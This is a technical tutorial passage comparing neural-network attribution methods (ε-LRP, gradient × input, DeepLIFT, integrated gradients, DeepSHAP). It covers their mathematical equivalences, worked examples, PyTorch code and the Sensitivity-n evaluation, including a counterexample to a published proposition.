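For an active ReLU this is z/(z + ε), a little below 1. With ε = 0.1, a unit with z = 1 passes on 91% of the signal, and a unit with z = 0.1 passes on half. In the PyTorch class from the first section, ε-LRP for ReLU needs only a new body for `g`:

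```python
def g(z, eps=1e-6):
    sign = torch.where(z < 0, -1.0, 1.0)
    return z.clamp(min=0) / (z + eps * sign)
```

The attribution is then the product of `x` and `x.grad`. The TensorFlow version by Ancona and colleagues adds ε without the sign. This is harmless for most values, but with tanh it causes a division by zero at z = −ε.

The formula also shows that relevance often stays bounded as zₖ approaches zero, even without ε. Rₖ contains the factor f(zₖ), and if f(0) = 0 and f is differentiable at 0, then f(zₖ)/zₖ tends to f′(0). The unbounded growth that worried Bach and colleagues, and that ε was meant to prevent, would occur if Rₖ stayed fixed. Because it is often not a danger, Arras and colleagues prefer to compute the gradient form directly, without ε. They add that the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary and that it distorts most where the denominator is small.

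Only z = 0 needs a convention, and the choice can change the attributions. For tanh(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 3), using the limit f′(0) = 1 gives attributions of (3, −3), while the ε-rule gives (0, 0). Arras and colleagues also set the signal to zero in this case. Both pairs sum to the output of 0, but only (3, −3) shows that two large contributions cancelled.

Specialised LRP toolboxes usually replace the backward step of every layer, whereas software that exploits the equivalence uses the gradient form and leaves linear layers unchanged. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead propagates relevance over the graph that frameworks already build to compute derivatives. Each node in this graph is an operation from the forward pass, and the edges lead from outputs back to inputs.

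### When the ratio equals the derivative

ε-LRP with a negligible ε gives the same result as gradient × input if f(z)/z = f′(z) at every unit. To find the functions for which this holds at every z other than zero, differentiate the ratio:

d/dz [f(z)/z] = (z·f′(z) − f(z)) / z²

The numerator is zero exactly when f(z)/z = f′(z). For this to hold at every nonzero z, f(z)/z must be constant for positive z and constant for negative z, though the two constants may differ. So f must be a straight line through zero on each side. ReLU meets this condition with slopes of 1 and 0, as does leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope such as 0.01 for negative z. This is why the running example gave (2, 2) under both methods.

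*Not Just a Black Box* proved the equivalence for ReLU networks in 2016, with the biases included in the denominators. Its discussion extends the result to all piecewise linear activations, but the result fails for some of them. For example, the function that equals z between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its derivative is 0 while its output divided by its input is 1/2.

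For other nonlinearities the two quantities can be far apart:

| Nonlinearity | z | f(z) | Derivative f′(z) | Ratio f(z)/z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| sigmoid | 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50.2 |
| sigmoid | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −49.8 |
| softplus | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 69.8 |

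Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU. For tanh at z = 2, the ratio is 0.48, which is the secant slope between 0 and 2 (the change in output divided by the change in input). Multiplying this ratio by z gives the unit's whole output, as a measure of contribution should. Using the derivative instead gives only a small part of the output because the unit has saturated.

Using the ratio instead of the derivative does not help when a ReLU is inactive, because both are zero. ε-LRP therefore also gives the input zero attribution in the earlier saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2.

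### Why sigmoid and softplus fail

The sigmoid's ratio of 50 at z = 0.01 is not a slope of the function at all, since the sigmoid is never steeper than 1/4. To see where it comes from, split the ratio in two:

f(z)/z = (f(z) − f(0))/z + f(0)/z

The term (f(z) − f(0))/z is the secant slope from 0 to z, which stays moderate. The term f(0)/z is zero for tanh and ReLU, but for the sigmoid it is 0.5/z, which grows without limit in magnitude as z approaches zero and changes sign there. So two inputs that put the unit at z = 0.01 and z = −0.01 produce nearly the same output but nearly opposite attributions.

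A single unit σ(x₁ − x₂), where σ is the sigmoid, outputs 0.50 at the input (3, 2.99). Without ε, LRP assigns about 150.7 to x₁ and −150.2 to x₂. These attributions sum to the output, as conservation requires, but they are this large only because z = x₁ − x₂ is close to zero. Gradient × input gives 0.75 and −0.75. Adding ε reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With ε = 0.001, the sigmoid's ratio of output to input can still reach 500, and these ratios multiply along a path through several such units.

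Ancona and colleagues saw this failure in digit classifiers with sigmoid and softplus units, where ε-LRP concentrated the attribution on a few pixels. They suggest that the unbounded ratio causes it. In their later measurements, ε-LRP also diverged from the other methods on these networks.

There are simple remedies for a sigmoid at the output. Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from a probability before explaining it, so that zero means the classifier is undecided. *Not Just a Black Box* explains the pre-activation instead of the probability.

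We can also shift a hidden unit's activation without changing the function the network computes, by replacing σ(z) with σ(z) − 1/2 and adding half of each outgoing weight to the bias of the unit it leads to. At z = 0.01, this reduces the ratio g from about 50 to 0.25. Moving a constant from one layer to the next thus changes g by a factor of 200, which shows how strongly ε-LRP can violate implementation invariance.

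### Is ε-LRP only gradient × input?

A common objection to LRP is that it repackages gradient × input. The objection is correct for a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, when every layer uses the ε-rule with a tiny ε. Adding max pooling doesn't change this, since both methods pass everything back to the largest value in the window.

In a ReLU network, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same numbers as ε-LRP, which weakens some of the arguments for LRP over gradients. Bach and colleagues object that the derivative at x has no direct relationship to the output f(x). This is true of the derivative alone, but it isn't a reason to prefer ε-LRP to the gradient multiplied by the input.

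In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues argue that gradients in deep networks are "shattered", meaning that they vary so erratically with the input that explanations based on them are noisy. They list avoiding this problem as one advantage of propagation methods such as LRP. In a ReLU network, however, the ε-rule with a negligible ε returns the gradient times the input, so any improvement must come from a larger ε or from other rules.

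Both methods are also limited because they multiply by the input, so an input of zero always gets an attribution of zero. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls this an obvious sign of bias and recommends special rules for the input layer. This matters for decoders because they infer which errors have occurred from a set of check results, and a result of zero may be as informative as any other.

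The objection does not hold outside these conditions. For tanh, the ratio of output to input is almost seven times the derivative at z = 2. Setting ε to 1, as in the tissue study, also changes the result, as do the αβ and γ rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently.

Transformers add two more differences, because LRP has its own rules for attention and normalisation. Arras and colleagues compared the methods on nearly 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which a language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. At least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb, so a good explanation should point to the subject. They counted how often one of the two words or word pieces with the highest attribution belonged to it:

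| Model | LRP | Gradient × input | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 36.5% | 24.1% |

On GPT-2 small, gradient × input did no better than chance, and LRP outperformed it by this measure. However, the two methods differ in several rules here, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing f′(z) with f(z)/z.

### A test against known dynamics

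Most comparisons of attribution methods lack a correct answer to compare with. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) address this by using the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the system's three variables a short time ahead. The forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance on test data.

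Since the equations are known, the true derivatives of the future state with respect to the present state can be computed without the network. Multiplying these derivatives by the present state gives a physical counterpart of gradient × input, which also serves as the reference for LRP. Higgs and colleagues compared three versions of LRP, with ε = 0.1, at 500 points. Their correlations with the network's own gradient × input were:

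| LRP rules | Correlation of signed attributions | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule in every layer | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| γ rule in the penultimate layer, ε-rule elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| αβ rule with positive contributions only in the penultimate layer, ε-rule elsewhere | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In theory, the ε-rule gives a correlation of 1 for a ReLU network when ε is negligible. The shortfall probably comes from using ε = 0.1, which damps units with small pre-activations. Changing the rule in a single layer had a much larger effect when the new rule discarded negative contributions. Those contributions matter in a forecast because weather and climate depend on a balance between opposing tendencies.

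Methods generally agreed well with the physical reference that matched their own definition. Except for the αβ version, the sizes of their attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with that reference, compared with 0.19 to 0.33 for a reference built on a different definition. A high correlation therefore means that the network and the method together reproduce a particular quantity from the true dynamics, but not that this quantity is the right one to calculate. For example, gradient × input in the original coordinates implicitly compares the input with the state where all three variables are zero, which the system never visits in its long-run motion.

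The agreement was also worst in the stable regions, where the network's forecasts were best. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. An implausible LRP map in such a region may accurately describe a network that has learned the wrong dynamics.

Larger Earth science models have no exact reference of this kind, and researchers mostly judge their LRP maps by eye. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Hoffman and co-workers of a network that forecasts the speed of Arctic sea ice. Its LRP maps highlighted known physical drivers such as wind. A 2022 study by Kim and co-workers went further by retraining a recurrent network that predicts fine-particle air pollution. A small subset of the inputs received about 80% of the relevance, and a network retrained on only those inputs lost no significant accuracy. The selected inputs were therefore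 sufficient for the forecast. But inputs in weather data are often strongly correlated, and one can then substitute for another, so the retrained network's accuracy does not confirm that the original relied on the right causes.

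## Change in output divided by change in input: DeepLIFT

The ratio f(z)/z in ε-LRP measures a unit's response from the point where its pre-activation and output are both zero. But a unit with a bias usually has a nonzero pre-activation when the network's input is zero, and a sigmoid never outputs zero. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) instead measures from the unit's pre-activation and output at the baseline. Its g is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its pre-activation. Computing the baseline values takes one extra forward pass.

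### Reference activations and multipliers

DeepLIFT starts by running the network on the baseline x̄ and recording what every unit does. Shrikumar and colleagues call these values reference activations. Let Δ stand for a quantity's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. The aim is to divide Δy among the changes Δxᵢ in the inputs, so that the contributions sum to Δy. Dividing an input's contribution by its change gives its multiplier:

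m(xᵢ → y) = (contribution of Δxᵢ to Δy) / Δxᵢ

A multiplier resembles a partial derivative, but over a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. Shrikumar and colleagues combine multipliers through the hidden units hⱼ in the same way as derivatives, and call this the chain rule for multipliers:

m(xᵢ → y) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → hⱼ) · m(hⱼ → y)

It remains to choose a multiplier for each elementary step:

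- **Linear steps.** The bias in zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ is the same in both forward passes, so it cancels and Δzⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢΔxᵢ. Input i contributes wⱼᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wⱼᵢ.
- **Nonlinearities.** The output f(z) depends on z alone, so z must receive credit for the whole change in f. Its multiplier is Δf/Δz. This is the Rescale rule.

DeepLIFT's alternative to the Rescale rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions differently and is covered in a later section.

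With the Rescale rule, the multipliers along a network path are its weights and one factor per nonlinearity,

g(z) = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the unit's pre-activation at the baseline. This is the secant slope of f between z̄ and z. The chain rule for multipliers is therefore the modified derivative with this g, which is how Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence. The attribution is (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)·∂ᵍy/∂xᵢ.

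If z = z̄, the ratio is 0/0, so DeepLIFT uses its limit, the derivative f′(z̄). This can happen even when the inputs have changed, because the changes may cancel in z, as in the earlier example of tanh(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 3).

### Completeness, layer by layer

Let xⱼ be the output of unit j, and let sⱼ be its backward signal when g is the secant slope. The claim is that Σⱼ Δxⱼ·sⱼ = Δy in every layer, including the input layer, where the terms are the attributions.

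1. At the output unit, the signal is 1 and the sum is Δy.
2. Suppose that the claim holds for a layer of units k. In the layer below, sⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ·g(zₖ)·sₖ. Substituting this and changing the order of summation gives Σⱼ Δxⱼ·sⱼ = Σₖ g(zₖ)·sₖ·(Σⱼ wₖⱼΔxⱼ).
3. The sum in brackets is Δzₖ, because the biases cancel.
4. By the definition of the secant slope, g(zₖ)·Δzₖ = Δxₖ. The right-hand side is therefore Σₖ Δxₖ·sₖ, which equals Δy by assumption.

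If Δzₖ = 0, then Δxₖ = 0, and step 4 holds for any value of g. The corresponding argument for ε-LRP fails at step 3 because Σⱼ wₖⱼxⱼ equals zₖ − bₖ rather than zₖ, and the difference is attributed to the biases.

### Saturation and thresholds

Saturation is the main reason to prefer a secant slope to a derivative. Take the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0):

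| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU is inactive at the input, so f′(z) and f(z)/z are both zero. Gradient × input and ε-LRP therefore give (0, 0), even though the inputs raised the output from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT instead uses the secant slope, −1/−2 = 1/2. Each path has two weights of −1, so each modified derivative is (−1)·(−1)·1/2 = 1/2, and the attributions are (1/2, 1/2).

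Removing one input at a time also misses the effect here. If we set either x₁ or x₂ to zero and leave the other at 1, the output is still 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network like this to argue against both gradients and single-feature perturbations.

The derivative causes a different problem near a threshold. For ReLU(x − 10), gradient × input is 0 just below x = 10, but at x = 10.01 it assigns 10.01 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is 0.01. With a zero baseline, the secant slope at x = 10.01 is 0.01/10.01, so DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to x. DeepLIFT's attribution grows continuously from zero as x passes 10.

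Shrikumar and colleagues saw such jumps in a network trained on simulated DNA, where they had planted motifs, short patterns that proteins bind to. A motif's gradient × input score rose abruptly at a certain match strength and barely changed above it, so some weak matches got very high scores. The scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients rose more gradually.

In the running example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 1), the secant slopes are:

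| Unit | z, from baseline to input | Output, from baseline to input | Secant slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/2 = 1 |
| h₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| y | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2/3 |

The modified derivative is 1·2/3 = 2/3 for x₁ and 1/2·2/3 = 1/3 for x₂. Multiplying each by the input's change of 2 gives attributions of (4/3, 2/3), which sum to the output of 2. Gradient × input and ε-LRP gave (2, 2), and integrated gradients gave (1, 1). DeepLIFT is the only one of the four to distinguish the inputs, and it gives less to x₂, whose hidden unit activates only above a threshold.

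### When DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP

Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals ε-LRP, with a negligible ε, if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0. The zero baseline then gives z̄ = 0 and f(z̄) = 0 at every unit, so the secant slope becomes f(z)/z. If all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, gradient × input and integrated gradients also give the same attributions, by the results of the previous two sections.

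The running example shows the effect of biases. The single sigmoid unit σ(x₁ − x₂) shows what happens when the condition f(0) = 0 fails. At (3, 2.99), ε-LRP gave attributions of about 150.7 and −150.2. The secant slope there is (σ(0.01) − σ(0))/0.01, or about 0.25, so DeepLIFT gives about 0.75 and −0.7475, which sum to the change in output, 0.0025. Subtracting f(z̄) removes the term f(0)/z that made the LRP ratio so large.

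### Relation to integrated gradients

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly if each network path crosses only one nonlinearity. Consider a hidden layer with a linear output, y = Σⱼ vⱼf(zⱼ) + c. As the input moves along the straight input path, each pre-activation also moves in a straight line, from z̄ⱼ to zⱼ. Integrated gradients is then

IGᵢ = Δxᵢ · Σⱼ wⱼᵢvⱼ · ∫₀¹ f′(z̄ⱼ + αΔzⱼ) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals (f(zⱼ) − f(z̄ⱼ))/Δzⱼ, which is DeepLIFT's g. The saturation example has this form, so integrated gradients also gives (1/2, 1/2) there.

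The running example has a second nonlinearity at the output, and the two methods give different results for two reasons. The first is that the average of a product is not the product of the averages, as we saw earlier when averaging f′ separately at each unit. For x₂, the product of the slopes at h₂ and y averages 1/2 along the input path, whereas DeepLIFT multiplies 1/2 by 2/3 and gets 1/3.

The difference for x₁ has a different cause, since the slope at h₁ is 1 along the whole path. It arises because z, the pre-activation of y, changes at an uneven rate, rising from −1 to 0 on the first half of the path and from 0 to 2 on the second. The output unit is therefore active for half of the path but for two thirds of the change in z, and the secant slope measures the two-thirds share.

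The path of the hidden units (h₁, h₂) shows both effects. As the input moves in a straight line, they go from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turn towards (2, 1). Integrated gradients follows this bent path. DeepLIFT behaves as if the hidden units had moved straight from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and applies integrated gradients to the output unit along that line. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as a layerwise form of integrated gradients, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the two are equal for a single layer.

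Ancona and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters on trained networks. They found very high correlations between the two methods, except in networks that multiply activations together. The next section describes their measurements.

### The implementation invariance objection

Sundararajan and colleagues trace DeepLIFT's violation of implementation invariance to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not, they argue, for secant slopes. For a quantity u that affects y through an intermediate quantity h, they print the inequality

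Δy/Δu ≠ (Δy/Δh) · (Δh/Δu)

This is wrong as printed. Secant slopes of functions of one variable multiply exactly, because Δh cancels on the right and leaves the two sides equal whenever Δh and Δu are not zero.

A network with a single input cannot violate the axiom either, however many hidden units it has. Completeness requires the only input to receive all of Δy, which is the same for every network that computes the function. With two inputs, completeness fixes only the total, and the split can depend on where the network applies its nonlinearities. The pair of networks from the section on integrated gradients shows this, again with the input (3, 1) and a zero baseline:

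| Network | g at x₁'s unit | g at x₂'s unit | g at the output unit | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The first network subtracts 1 at the output unit, whose secant slope of 1/2 scales down the contributions of x₁ and x₂ from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. The second network subtracts 1 at x₁'s own unit, which reduces the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2 and leaves that of x₂ at −1.

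Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives different attributions for this pair, but this depends on the version of LRP. The ε-rule with biases in the denominators equals gradient × input on ReLU networks and gives (3, −1) for both. Without the biases in the denominators, LRP gives the same two results as DeepLIFT.

The violation can be arbitrarily large. Subtracting the second network from the first and multiplying the difference by 100 gives a network that outputs 0 for every input, yet DeepLIFT gives it attributions of (−50, 50) at (3, 1). These sum to zero, as completeness requires, but they violate sensitivity (b), because neither input affects the output. Adding this network to another one would change the attributions but not the predictions. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) showed a similar effect in a real image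 classifier, VGG19, for an LRP rule that ignores negative contributions. Adding a layer that left the classifier's function unchanged moved nearly all the attribution to parts of the image that had no connection to the output.

Nobody trains a network to contain such a layer, so the practical worry is milder. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training from different random starting points may produce different weights for the same function. They find it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise warns that attributions may reflect unimportant features of the model's structure. Ancona also co-wrote *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019), which adopts the axiom and accepts that DeepLIFT fails it.

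*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that DeepLIFT can treat two redundant features differently because its multipliers depend on each feature's weights. This objection is less specific to DeepLIFT. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is 3x₁ + x₂, integrated gradients also attributes three times as much to x₁ as to x₂.

### Replies to the objection

The developers of DeepLIFT concede the point and weigh it against speed. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, compared DeepLIFT with a version of integrated gradients for hidden units, which they prove equal to conductance. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits. For each image they took the 10% of units in a layer that differed most from their reference activations, and reset them to those references. The error is the gap between the actual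 change in the output and the change predicted by summing the units' attributions:

| Method | Mean error, first convolutional layer | Mean error, second convolutional layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 s |
| Gradient × difference from the baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 s |

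The errors were almost the same, and DeepLIFT was about 40 times faster than integrated gradients with 10 steps. Part of the speed difference comes from the code, which handled the input path of one image at a time, and better batching would reduce it. The ordinary gradient did as well as the other methods, which suggests that saturation hardly mattered in this test. The test therefore gives little information about which way of averaging slopes is better.

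DeepLIFT's agreement with integrated gradients partly answers the objection. Integrated gradients gives equivalent networks the same attributions, so if DeepLIFT stays close to it on both networks of an equivalent pair, DeepLIFT's two sets of attributions must also be close to each other. The violation can be large only if the two methods disagree substantially on at least one of the networks.

Another reply is that attribution methods need not satisfy the axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues build invariance into their definition of an attribution method, but note that one could also study methods that depend on the implementation. Attributions to hidden units must depend on it, because two networks that compute the same function can have different hidden units.

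The invariance of integrated gradients also has a drawback, because the method evaluates the network at every point between the baseline and the input. DNA models represent each letter by a one and three zeros, so the intermediate points are mixtures of letters that never occur in the data. NVIDIA's 2019 talk *Understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning* warns that networks can behave chaotically on such points, and suggests this as a reason why integrated gradients sometimes does worse than gradient × input on DNA. DeepLIFT runs the network only on the input and the baseline, but it then combines slopes as if the activations in each intermediate layer had moved in a straight line from their baseline values to their values on the input.

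An attribution method that depends on a network's wiring should at least respond when a change in the wiring alters what the network computes. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested this by replacing the weights of an image classifier's last layer with random ones. Of the modified backpropagation methods it tested, only DeepLIFT passed. Seven others, including guided backpropagation, failed because their maps hardly depended on the last layer.

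### DeepLIFT in Captum

Most current implementations override gradients, as the first section described. The only difficulty is that g needs the pre-activations from two forward passes. Captum solves this by stacking the input and the baseline into one batch, so that every unit sees both. The same trick works with the PyTorch class from the first section:

```python
def g(z, eps=1e-10):
    z_in, z_base = z.chunk(2)              # input half, baseline half
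    dz = z_in - z_base
    df = z_in.clamp(min=0) - z_base.clamp(min=0)
    slope = torch.where(dz.abs() < eps, (z_in > 0).float(), df / dz)
    return torch.cat([slope, slope])

x = torch.tensor([[2., 2.], [0., 0.]], requires_grad=True)
y = relu(relu(x[:, 0]) + relu(x[:, 1] - 1) - 1)
y[0].backward()
attribution = ((x[0] - x[1]) * x.grad[0]).detach()    # (4/3, 2/3)
```

Like this code, Captum multiplies the incoming signal by Δf/Δz and uses the ordinary gradient when Δz is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. It attaches the rule to the network's layer objects and stores each layer's values there, so a model that uses one ReLU object in several places raises an error. Operations written as plain function calls have no layer object, so Captum now intercepts the common ones separately. It supports only the Rescale rule, and can return the difference between the sum of the attributions and Δy as a check.

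That check is useful because an operation without a rule usually breaks completeness with no other symptom. The DNA-model library tangermeme, whose DeepLIFT code derives from Captum's, treats any operation it does not recognise as linear, so it runs the check every time and warns if the mismatch is too large. In an example from tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, the mismatch was at most about 10⁻⁶ on a CPU and 5·10⁻⁴ on a GPU, where rounding errors are larger.

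Users must also choose which output to explain. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the pre-activation of a final sigmoid or softmax rather than the probability. Consider σ(x₁ + x₂) with a zero baseline. At (100, 0), the output rises from 0.5 to almost 1, so x₁ contributes about 0.5. At (100, 100), the output is practically the same, and completeness requires the two inputs' contributions to sum to about 0.5, so x₁ contributes only about 0.25. Its contribution to the pre-activation is 100 in both cases.

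The same code can start from a hidden layer instead of the output. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) first finds a minimal set of units in the last hidden layer that guarantees an image classifier's prediction, then uses DeepLIFT or integrated gradients to show which pixels drive those units.

### Many baselines: DeepSHAP

Every DeepLIFT attribution is relative to a particular reference input. According to the documentation of Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the original code, the reference should keep the properties we don't care about and scramble the ones we do. For example, using a blurred copy of a photograph as the reference highlights the outlines of objects. The documentation also suggests averaging the attributions over several references, which takes little compute because each one needs only a single backward pass.

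DeepSHAP turns this averaging into a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a feature's effect over all switching orders, as in the Shapley–Shubik method. In the running example, switching x₁ raises the output by 1 if it goes first and by 2 if it goes second. Switching x₂ raises it by 0 if it goes first and by 1 if it goes second. The Shapley values are therefore (3/2, 1/2), and DeepLIFT's (4/3, 2/3) is closer to these than integrated gradients' (1, 1).

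Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, correct an earlier version of the method, which averaged the baselines and then ran DeepLIFT once. Suppose the model is ReLU(x − 1), the input is 2 and the baselines are 0 and 2. The average baseline is 1, where the output is 0, so x gets an attribution of 1. If we instead compute an attribution for each baseline, we get 1 and 0. Their average is 1/2, which equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Chen and colleagues show that the second procedure, not the first, follows from the Shapley value when the model is nonlinear.

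Averaging also reduces the bias against features that equal the baseline, such as black pixels when the baseline is black. Chen and colleagues compared a black baseline with 1,000 random training images on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Dark pixels were common in the image but received very little of the attribution with the black baseline and a large share of it with the random images.

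The choice of baselines also changes the question. Chen and colleagues explained a network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex were the main factors when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend grouping people by traits they can't change, such as age and sex, and drawing baselines from the person's own group.

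Their paper also extends the Rescale rule beyond neural networks. When one model's output is an input to another, as when a bank's model uses a credit score, they divide the score's attribution by the score's change from the baseline to get a multiplier, which they pass back into the model that produced the score. That model may be a set of decision trees, and its owner does not have to share it with the bank.

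In genomics, the usual baselines are shuffled copies of the input sequence. tangermeme's shuffle destroys the motifs but preserves the frequencies of adjacent pairs of letters, and so the overall composition. It uses 20 copies by default. Its tutorial inserts two copies of a motif into a random sequence. With a single shuffled baseline, several positions inside the second motif get an attribution of zero because the shuffled sequence happens to have the same letter there. As the number of shuffles rises to 50, the attributions for the two motifs become more alike, though each added shuffle helps less. The tutorial also mentions all-zero and uniform baselines, and its author doubts that anyone knows which reference is best, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate them.

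## The Sensitivity-n experiments comparing the four methods

For the running example at the input (2, 2), gradient × input and ε-LRP both give the attributions (2, 2), integrated gradients gives (1, 1) and DeepLIFT gives (4/3, 2/3). One way to choose between the methods is to remove features from the input and compare their attributions with the change in the output. Ancona and colleagues turned this idea into a property called Sensitivity-n and used it to compare the four methods on twelve networks.

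### The definition

Removing a feature here means setting it to zero. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set T of n features, the attributions in T sum to the drop in the output when we remove all of T at once:

Σ over i in T of Rᵢ = F(x) − F(x with the features in T set to zero)

When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline. When n is 1, each attribution must equal the drop in the output from removing that feature alone. Despite its name, the property concerns features' contributions to the output, not derivatives.

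In the running example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 1), the output at (2, 2) is 2, and removing features has these effects:

| Removed | New output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1 | 1 |
| Both | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0 | 2 |

Sensitivity-1 requires the attributions (2, 1), which sum to 3, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 2, so no attribution can satisfy both. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy only Sensitivity-2, while gradient × input and ε-LRP satisfy neither.

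### Occlusion as a comparison

The attributions (2, 1) come from one-feature occlusion, which removes each feature in turn and records the drop in the output. Ancona and colleagues included it as a comparison because it satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction, though it is much slower than the other four methods.

Occlusion's attribution is also the input multiplied by an average derivative. For feature i, the average is taken as xᵢ moves from zero to its actual value while the other features stay fixed. For x₁ in the running example, this path is the line from (0, 2) to (2, 2), where the derivative is always 1. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal instead, where the derivative is 0 for the first half.

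Occlusion removes one feature while leaving the others in place, so it can count the same effect twice. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* divides an output into the independent effect of each feature and the interaction effects of groups. In the running example, the output is 1 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂ and 2 with both. The independent effects are therefore 1 and 0, and the remaining 1 is an interaction. Occlusion gives the whole interaction to each feature, (1 + 1, 0 + 1), so its attributions sum to 3 instead of 2. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, and integrated gradients in this example gives all of it to x₂.

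### Proposition 4 and a counterexample

Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that the four methods and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for all n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the inputs of the task. In that case all five give the same attributions.

The "only if" part is wrong. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + x₂

The function F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + x₂ isn't linear, since F(1, 0) + F(−1, 0) = 1 but F(0, 0) = 0. Removing x₁ lowers the output by ReLU(x₁), removing x₂ lowers it by x₂, and removing both lowers it by the sum. All five methods return (ReLU(x₁), x₂), whatever the signs of the inputs, so they satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 for F.

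One step of the proof wrongly asserts that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint removal changes the output by something other than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. A model that is nonlinear only within individual features has no such pair.

The rest of the argument holds. If such a pair exists, a method that assigns one number to each feature must violate Sensitivity-1 or Sensitivity-2. So if a method satisfies both at every input, no two features interact, and the cost of removing a feature does not depend on which others are already at zero. Removing the features one after another then gives

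F(x) = F(0) + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

where each h depends on one feature and may be nonlinear. The proof therefore establishes that the model is additive, not that it is linear. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, find the same boundary for methods that integrate derivatives along an input path. On an additive model every path between the same two endpoints gives the same attributions, and only interactions between features make the choice of path matter.

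However, additivity alone does not make all five methods correct. For ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ at (2, 2), removing x₁ lowers the output by 1, but gradient × input attributes 2 to x₁. Gradient × input is correct at every input only if each h is a straight line on either side of zero, as in the earlier counterexample.

The "if" part also needs care, because the proof defines a linear model as a network without nonlinear units. A network with nonlinear units can still compute a linear function, and DeepLIFT may then violate Sensitivity-1, as it does on the previous section's network that outputs 0 for every input.

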